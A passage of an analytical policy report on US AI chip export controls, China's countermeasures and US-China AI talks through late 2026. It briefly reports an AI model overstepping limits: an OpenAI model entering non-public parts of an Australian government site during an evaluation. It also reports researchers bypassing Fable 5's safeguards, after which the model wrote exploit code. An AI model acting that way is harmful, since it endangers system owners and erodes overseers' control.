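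BIS responded on Sunday 31 May 2026 with guidance that the requirement still applied, a weekend release that Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of Holland & Knight described as rare. But BIS (2026) also told data centres they could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". Officials presented the guidance as a clarification of an existing rule, though companies that had believed the gap was real probably saw it as a new one.

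Policy on individual chips changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there, and the company wrote off billions of dollars of inventory. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

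On 15 January, BIS put that offer into law with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which lets it consider applications for chips like the H200 case by case. The rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay deliveries to American customers, and buyers must screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

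A rule of 30 September 2025 extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by a firm on the list, which would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026, after a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. Besides limiting data centres, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American-owned company. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert chips elsewhere. The rule covers Singapore even though it belongs to Pax Silica, and it also covers Indonesia and Brazil, which belong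 to WAICO.

The same document also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The latest tightening therefore both added and removed restrictions, although the administration had not been enforcing the ones it removed.

### China's countermeasures

China has responded more often with restrictions on minerals than on chips, using the dominance in refining that prompted Pax Silica. Three days after the October 2023 rule, it announced that graphite exports would require permits, but it did not call this retaliation. In December 2024 it responded in one day, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) noted that China also barred sales of "dual use" minerals to American military users. The consultancy thought Beijing might still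 want to keep some political room to deal with the incoming president.

The rare-earth controls were more powerful. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Car factories in several countries soon ran short of them. On 9 October, nine days after the American rule on subsidiaries, China claimed authority over goods made abroad with even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, in effect copying the foreign direct product rule. It also said it would review case by case any rare-earth exports for the most advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses.

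Within weeks, China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. China kept the April controls.

China has also discouraged its companies from buying chips that the United States allows Nvidia to sell them. In July 2025, about two weeks after the United States reversed the H20 ban, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. The regulator later reportedly told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia product made for the Chinese market, and officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

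Demand for the H200 looks weak as well. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He attributed the shortage to China's effort to build its own chips and said the country was "probably many years behind". Bessent gave no figures and had an interest in portraying the administration's policy as firm.

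The burdensome licence conditions may also explain the weak orders, as may the risk that another policy change will cut off a buyer's supply. Chinese firms could also rent better chips abroad until November, which made an H200 at home less attractive. If that was the main reason, orders should rise now that the United States has restricted renting. If they stay low, Beijing's preference for Chinese chips is the more likely explanation.

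### The order to cut off Anthropic's foreign users

For 19 days in the summer of 2026, the American government applied export controls to two finished AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either one, wherever they lived. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone.

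The government cited national security without giving specifics. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, they found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted to show that the danger was small, but if its tests were sound, the order kept very little from foreign attackers.

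Close allies lost access on the same terms as everyone else. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) named Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and reported that French and German intelligence agencies had turned to European companies. China lost little because Anthropic already did not offer its models there.

G7 leaders met at Évian a few days later. On the way there, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). A researcher at a Brussels think tank told Chan that losing access to advanced models could leave Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position". The headline of Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI 'kill switch' become reality at G7* (2026) refers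 to an older worry that Washington could switch off its allies' technology. Canada and the European Commission had both announced plans to reduce their dependence earlier that month, so some of the anxiety predated the order.

G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. At a closed lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported that Canada supported the idea but nothing binding came of it.

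The government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also promised to:

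- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about serious ways round those safeguards
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other companies on a common voluntary standard.

Anthropic hoped that these arrangements could be the start of a template for global coordination. They might help, because a government that tests its own companies' models will have the staff and methods it needs to carry out an international agreement. However, the promises were made to only one government, and they followed an order that gave other governments a strong reason to build their own models. If several of them succeed, the United States and China will no longer have authority over nearly all the important developers, and any agreement will need more parties.

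### Whether talks stop when controls tighten

If chip controls stop diplomacy, US-China contacts on AI should stop after each tightening and resume after each relaxation. The table lists the main changes in chip policy and the nearest US-China contact on AI within 90 days before or after each one. A leaders' meeting counts if either government reported that AI came up. The table omits the Anthropic order, which was not aimed specifically at China, and the May 2026 guidance, which restated an existing rule.

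| Date | Change | Direction | Nearest contact on AI | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad chip controls | Tighter | None known | – |
| 17 October 2023 | More chips and countries | Tighter | Leaders agree in California to hold talks on AI | 29 days after |
| 2 December 2024 | Memory, equipment and 140 organisations | Tighter | Leaders agree in Lima that humans must control nuclear weapons | 16 days before |
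| 13 January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Tighter | The Lima meeting | 58 days before |
| 9 April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | Tighter | None known | – |
| 13 May 2025 | Diffusion rule dropped | Looser | None known | – |
| 14 July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | None known | – |
| 30 September 2025 | Subsidiaries of listed firms | Tighter | Leaders meet in Busan; China names AI as a field for cooperation | 30 days after |
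| 10 November 2025 | Rule on subsidiaries suspended | Looser | The Busan meeting | 11 days before |
| 15 January 2026 | H200 licences | Looser | The Busan meeting | 77 days before |
| 16 November 2026 | Data centres abroad and five more countries | Tighter | Leaders meet in Shenzhen and reach an understanding on military AI | 3 days after |

The United States and China had contacts on AI within 90 days after three of the seven times export controls were tightened. No contacts are known to have taken place within 90 days after any of the four times controls were relaxed. Tighter controls therefore do not always shut down talks on AI. In 2023, four weeks after a major expansion of the controls, the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start such talks, which their officials held in Geneva the following May.

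China has shown that it will suspend talks in protest. In July 2024 it stopped nuclear arms control talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It has not publicly cancelled talks on AI over chip export controls.

The timing of the presidents' meetings explains most of the pattern, so it does not establish that tightening controls helps. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the two presidents met between 30 October and 19 November, usually around a regional or G20 summit. Any measure issued in the half of the year from about mid-August to mid-February falls within 90 days of that period. Eight of the 11 changes came in those months. The other three came between April and July 2025, at a time of year with no leaders' meeting and in the middle of a tariff war.

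Other events also complicate the comparison. No talks on AI followed the controls of December 2024 and January 2025, but a new US administration with little interest in AI safety took office on 20 January 2025. The change of administration alone could explain the lack of talks.

Diplomacy can also influence controls. On the day BIS issued the November rule, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If officials delay controls when relations are delicate and wait until they expect talks to survive, the talks will usually survive. The record would then look reassuring even if a badly timed control could have derailed them.

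Dates also can't show what negotiators would have achieved without the controls. Two governments may keep meeting but refuse to discuss important issues because neither trusts the other. All the contacts in the table produced either promises to talk or broad principles. This is consistent with the controls having made cooperation shallower without stopping the meetings, but also with the two governments never having been close to a deeper agreement.

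### New restrictions on the eve of a summit

The strongest evidence that controls don't prevent agreement comes from November 2026. BIS released its rule on the day Trump left for Asia, and it took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that competition over the technology would not affect this.

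The administration seems to have chosen the date under domestic pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting too late on Megaspeed. In its press release, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which can be read as the Commerce Department making clear that the rule was not its idea.

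China may have had reasons not to press the matter. Xi was hosting the Asia-Pacific leaders that week, and a quarrel would have spoiled the event. His government also already wanted Chinese firms to use Chinese chips, so a rule that made foreign chips harder to rent partly served its aims. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials had said beforehand that Trump did not plan to raise the Nvidia affair with Xi.

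The rule had also barely affected Chinese companies by then. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses those licences, Chinese developers could lose computing power they are using now, and a dispute with large sums at stake will test the two governments' new channels. An understanding reached in three days is little evidence of whether the channels would survive that, but it does show that China will agree to a general principle on military AI while the United States is restricting its access to chips.

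### Lost trust or useful leverage

Critics of the controls argue that no government will accept limits on its AI from a rival that is trying to keep it behind. A Chinese official who hears an American proposal to restrict large training runs has good reason to suspect that it is another export control, because the stated aim of the November rule is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. Each round of controls and countermeasures makes that suspicion more reasonable. The repeated reversals are a further problem, because a government that changes its chip policy several times in a year will struggle to convince anyone that it will keep a promise about AI.

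The critics also think the controls push China towards making its own chips. China was funding a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the controls probably gave Chinese firms a stronger reason to buy from Huawei even when its products were worse than foreign ones. Those sales pay for improvements.

Supporters reply that the controls give the United States something to trade, and the evidence partly supports this. American officials linked the return of the H20 to a deal over rare-earth magnets, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of a truce in which China suspended controls of its own. But the United States has used this leverage for minerals, trade and a share of Nvidia's revenue. It has not publicly offered China chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. The few orders for the H200 suggest that such an offer would be worth less to China now than in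 2023, although the demand for rented chips in Southeast Asia suggests that it would still have some value.

The other argument in favour is that export controls could help with verification. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a handful of companies can design. Like Pax Silica's planned tracking system, export controls produce records of where these chips go, and inspectors could use those records to estimate how much training a country or company can do. Data centres must now find out who owns the companies that rent from them, and ABC News reported that a Senate proposal would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after their sale.

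China would trust these records no more than Pax Silica's unless both sides could see them and they also covered data centres in America. Records of American chips also don't cover Huawei's. If the Chinese industry becomes more successful, inspectors could trace a smaller share of the world's computing power through Nvidia's customers, and an agreement would depend more on China opening its own factories and data centres to inspectors.

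Both arguments therefore depend on how quickly China can replace American chips. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the United States has time to offer access in exchange for limits on AI, and a supply chain that both countries rely on could still help verify those limits. If China catches up sooner, that offer will soon lose its value, and the controls will have reduced trust without producing an agreement.

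## Direct talks between the United States and China

The United States and China would have to discuss AI directly before they could trade chips for limits on AI or inspect each other's data centres. Officials from the two governments are known to have held talks on AI only twice, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have discussed it more often, and most of what the two countries have agreed on AI comes from those meetings.

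Each government publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout. Neither readout is neutral, because officials leave out what embarrasses them, but readers can compare the two. Both governments are willing to be publicly associated with any point that appears in both readouts. When a point appears in only one, the other government may have understood it differently or may not want to be held to it.

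| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | Agreement to hold talks on AI | Both |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, Geneva | Exchange of views | Both |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both |
| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi, Busan | AI named as a field for cooperation | China |
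| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold government talks on AI | Both |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He, New York | AI discussed alongside trade | Both |
| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | SI Dialogue and incident channel | Both |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in major military action | United States |

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

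*Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), published in China Daily, reported that both sides called the Geneva talks "constructive". But the talks produced no joint statement, shared project or new rules. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likened the meeting to "setting up the table".

In its readout, the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the stalled talks partly on who attended. They want both governments to send senior officials together with real technical experts. That seems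 right, because a government needs engineers to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities works and senior officials to commit to using it.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this position and added that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear statement is still the most specific limit on the use of AI that both have put in writing. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, nevertheless described the results of the official talks as modest.

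The Lima statement covers the decision to launch, but not the systems that inform it. If an AI system analysing radar data warned a president that missiles would land in ten minutes, the president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would have little time to check the warning. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to see how much they rely on AI. An analysis from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic and that AI may have benefits there. It recommends that the two countries identify red lines both could accept. The two governments have not published any beyond the one in the Lima statement.

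### Twenty-eight months without official talks

The Geneva meeting had no second round. The gap in talks began in the Biden administration's last eight months, although most of it fell under Trump. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, described the planned September talks as the first on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office.

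Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after officials worked out a trade truce in Kuala Lumpur. The truce ended the worst of the tariff war but did not commit either country to anything on AI safety. An unofficial meeting of American and Chinese specialists also finished on 30 October. They agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can address alone, and that negotiation could still ease disputes over tariffs and market access (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

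Chinese experts then called publicly for official talks. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences urged the two governments to revive them, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. The newsletter aisafetychina, which collected their remarks, concluded that China's policy community seemed open to a dialogue about advanced AI. They do not speak for the government, but officials rarely let prominent figures campaign abroad for something the government firmly opposes.

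The most likely cause of the change on the American side was the threat that new models posed to computer security. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institution, supported putting AI on the agenda for Trump's visit to Beijing that May. It noted that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Bessent had already warned that AI could help someone attack American banks on a large scale. That concern may also explain why the Treasury, rather than the State Department or the White House science office, came to lead the talks for the United States.

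Trump's visit was the first by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). On 19 May, four days after the visit ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's spokesperson spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance for the whole international community. Bessent described a narrower purpose on CNBC, saying he wanted to work out best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

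### New York and Washington in September 2026

Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. The meeting was mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end, without details. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the American delegation proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

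Before he met Xi, Trump played down the prospects for AI guardrails. He wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) also quoted a Bloomberg report that he expected no moves towards guardrails at the summit. By then, several leaders of American AI companies had called for slower development. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, while Chinese officials and state media called one of the warnings fearmongering meant to help America. This apparent mutual suspicion was a poor basis for negotiating about AI risk.

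Xi was more encouraging in public. He told Trump that the two countries might compete on AI but "may cooperate even more", and that they should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also said that AI must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The remark about guarding against each other was probably also a complaint about export controls.

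The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and China's foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. Both describe a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, in passages so similar that officials must have worked from a shared draft. The two texts differ as follows.

| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
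|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
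| Agreed term | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The two governments' accounts directly conflict only in the last row. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's list contains no such agreement and Chinese officials have continued to say AI. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, so if an ordinary model caused serious harm, an official who wanted to avoid reporting it could argue that no "SI incident" had occurred. This may never matter, because the two governments seem to mean the same thing.

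The other differences are smaller. The American text describes the dialogue as already existing, while the Chinese text records only a decision to create it. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that officials counted the New York talks as the first.

Neither passage specifies which officials would attend, which topics they would cover or how often they would meet. The commitment to discuss risks and benefits goes no further than what the two governments did in Geneva, but the channel is new.

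China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described a somewhat broader agreement than one to exchange views. He said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi had used similar words in his meeting with Trump, but the phrase does not appear in either published passage on the dialogue.

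Within days, both governments also set limits on the dialogue's role. Kratsios wrote that talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI. Guo replied that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington treats talks with China as an alternative to global rules, while Beijing wants both.

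Guo also called the dialogue "integral" to a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Wang defined respect to include each side's territorial integrity and core interests, terms that Chinese officials regularly use when discussing Taiwan. China could therefore cite an American arms sale to Taiwan as grounds for suspending the AI talks, as it did when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024.

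The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the AP that the working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum would be separate from the AI channel, but they overlap in practice because an AI system that breaks into a military network could set off both an AI crisis and a military one.

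### What the incident channel would need to work

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Setting up the line is easier than making it useful in an emergency, which also requires a threshold for sending an alert, staff who can act on one, and an agreed response. Neither government had made any of these public by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They may have settled some of them privately, but AI companies would find it hard to apply a threshold that nobody outside government knows.

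The American proposal in New York would have set the threshold at threats to national security. Each government defines national security for itself, so the two could easily disagree about whether an event qualifies. In June 2026, for example, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. American officials might not have called that such a threat. But if the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its staff would have seen an intrusion by an American company's system and could not have known whether it was an accident or espionage.

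A better reporting threshold might therefore depend on what happened rather than on how serious the reporting government thinks it is. The two governments could agree to report any case in which a frontier model gains unauthorised access to a computer system in the other country or someone steals a model's weights. This would produce some unnecessary alerts, but it would make it harder for officials to avoid reporting an incident because it embarrassed them.

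It is also unclear whose incidents each government must report. Bessent described warnings about a government's own models. Such warnings work for a model running on a company's servers, but less well for China's open models. If criminals in a third country use one to attack an American hospital, China may learn of it later than the United States does.

Staffing matters because an alert may arrive at any hour, and the person who receives it has to understand the technical details and reach a senior official quickly. Political willingness is just as important. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such conversations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need counterpart institutions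 that can define risk thresholds, evaluate models and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. Responsibility is currently scattered. For example, the Treasury secretary has led for the United States, but the Treasury does not test frontier models.

An alert could make matters worse if the two countries have not agreed how to respond to it. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that they lack such an understanding and that one side might therefore misread a technical event as an attack. They could agree, for instance, that the sender will shut the model down and share what its engineers know, while the recipient will not retaliate for a set number of hours. Governments may still hesitate to send an alert, because it would reveal what their companies' models can do and that a company has lost control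 of one. They are most likely to use the channel when they expect the other side to trace the incident to them anyway.

The Cold War precedent suggests that an incomplete channel can improve. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not agree until 1971 to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation. In 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging notifications. The AI channel is only two months old, so its missing parts are not a sign of failure. But the superpowers took 24 years to build their system, and the United States and China may not have that long with frontier AI.

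### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither topic.

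A week later the governments had still not announced a separate date. The presidents met on 19 November, but neither China's readout nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. It is therefore unclear whether officials held the exchange, counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or missed the date.

Missing the date would be a bad sign, because it was the only deadline in the agreement. But officials sometimes meet without publicity, especially on security matters, so the absence of a public report is weaker evidence of failure than a cancellation would be. The two sides might also have preferred to wait for the "action plan" for the whole relationship, which they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

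### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI, and counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to AsiaOne, he described the understanding in two ways. One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the other was that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

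The "any" version would restrict weapons that both armed forces are developing, while the "major" version would leave most of them alone. An autonomous drone that selects and strikes one vehicle has made a military decision, but few officers would call the strike a major operation. Being "involved" is also a weak requirement, since a commander who approves a plan in the morning has been involved in everything the machines do that afternoon.

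China's account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout presents this as his own appeal rather than a joint decision, and does not mention military use. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the foreign ministry reported that Trump, too, wanted the two countries to work together on super intelligence, but it mentioned no agreed way of doing so.

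Xi's general statement is compatible with what Bessent described, and Chinese officials have said for years that humans should control AI. Beijing may have seen no need to mention the military part explicitly, although it did so in Lima, in nearly the same terms as Washington. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more weapons than the Lima statement, and the only source for it so far is one American official's television interview. In A Coruña nine months earlier, both countries had also declined to endorse principles on human responsibility for AI weapons, which is another reason to wait for a written text.

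The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" has even weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview with Trump. It quotes him as saying that the two presidents thought it was "good to have at least minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The article gives sums in yen as well as dollars, so it may be based on a Japanese report, and the quotations may have been translated twice. The phrase does not appear in China's readout or, as far as is known, in any other document from either government. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) publicised a different interview, with Fox News. If Trump did say it, the remark shows that he had become more willing since September to use the word "guardrails", but it is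 not evidence that the two countries agreed on a rule.

On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that might control or stifle AI. EconoTimes reported that he acknowledged the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His position is consistent if he thinks two governments can manage the dangers without giving an international body authority over American companies. But it means the guardrails he has in mind are unlikely to bind other countries.

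Bessent also set limits on cooperation. In his speech of 10 November he warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries and said their interests would not always coincide. After Shenzhen he argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. An official who believes that safety depends on staying ahead will find it much harder to accept a limit on how fast American companies develop AI than to share testing methods or accept a hotline.

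Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described the two presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, but their disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved three days after the latest American restrictions.

### How much the talks should try to cover

Supporters of the dialogue disagree about what it should cover. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practice, without negotiations. Officials would discuss cyberattacks, help with weapons and unreliable AI systems, but not export controls, open models or access to American models. This would avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, where each side raised its grievances. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, likewise thinks cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust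 could hinder it.

However, this agenda leaves out open-weight models, the subject that matters most for Bessent's original aim. A government can't keep powerful models away from terrorists or criminals if companies publish the weights. Chinese companies publish the weights of frontier models more often than American companies do, so the United States would eventually have to ask China to restrict its companies' most successful way of reaching foreign users. China would probably ask for chips in return.

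Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory, an online magazine on Taiwan and the region. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues in the same article that publicly portraying Chinese AI as dependent on loopholes and "illicit extraction" will make technical talks harder. Sceptics fear that a dialogue could backfire, and Semafor found that the disagreement does not follow party lines.

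Asia Society expects something between these positions to emerge over at least one to two years. Expert bodies overseen by senior officials would compare evaluations, and the governments would adopt small confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. They might later add loss of control over AI and AI systems that improve themselves. This is the most plausible route to a deeper agreement, because each step would test whether the previous one worked. But it requires the two governments to keep meeting on AI for years, which they have not yet managed to do.

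### A reversal, or a change of form

The lapsed channel between the United States and China reopened after 28 months, under an American administration that rejects global governance of AI. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic view, that opportunities for cooperation are simply disappearing. It also weakens the claim that the change of administration in January 2025 ended the prospects for talks with China.

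Contact between the United States and China has recovered more than the substance of their talks. The Geneva talks produced an exchange of views, and the SI Dialogue should lead to another. The incident channel would add a permanent mechanism if it starts working, and the Shenzhen understanding would add substance if China confirms it. So far the two governments have not agreed on anything that changes what frontier developers may do, and outsiders could not check any of their commitments. They are still arranging talks and have not met the minimum standard for a meaningful agreement.

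"From broad rules to narrow risk management" is a fair description of American policy but a less accurate one of the two countries together. In 2023 and 2024, the United States took part in both broad declarations and bilateral talks. It then dropped its support for global governance and let the talks lapse, and has since revived only the talks. China supported the UN throughout and also founded WAICO. Bilateral talks have therefore replaced broader cooperation only for the United States, and neither government has yet used them to take on the verifiable obligations that would make a narrow deal worth more than a broad one.

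The revival also depends heavily on Trump and Xi, who met three times in about six months. Every announcement on AI came around one of those meetings. A dispute over Taiwan, a collapse of the trade truce or a loss of interest by either president could stop the talks before officials have set up anything that can continue without the two presidents.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. They still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires in January, so they will have less time for AI. A wider agreement there looks unlikely because, as Stan reported, the United States is the host and has asked the G20 not to govern AI. More realistic outcomes are a written version of the military understanding in both countries' readouts, a date for the next session of the dialogue, and a named office in each capital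 to answer the incident channel.

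## Scientific and technical cooperation among institutes and researchers

American and Chinese officials went 28 months without holding talks on AI, but scientists from the two countries kept meeting and publishing together. Their work could help a later agreement, because governments can't limit dangerous models without tests that both sides trust. The work is weaker evidence of what governments will accept, since a scientist who signs a statement doesn't commit anyone else to it. Government institutes have also tested models together, but China hasn't taken part.

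### Ten institutes and three joint tests

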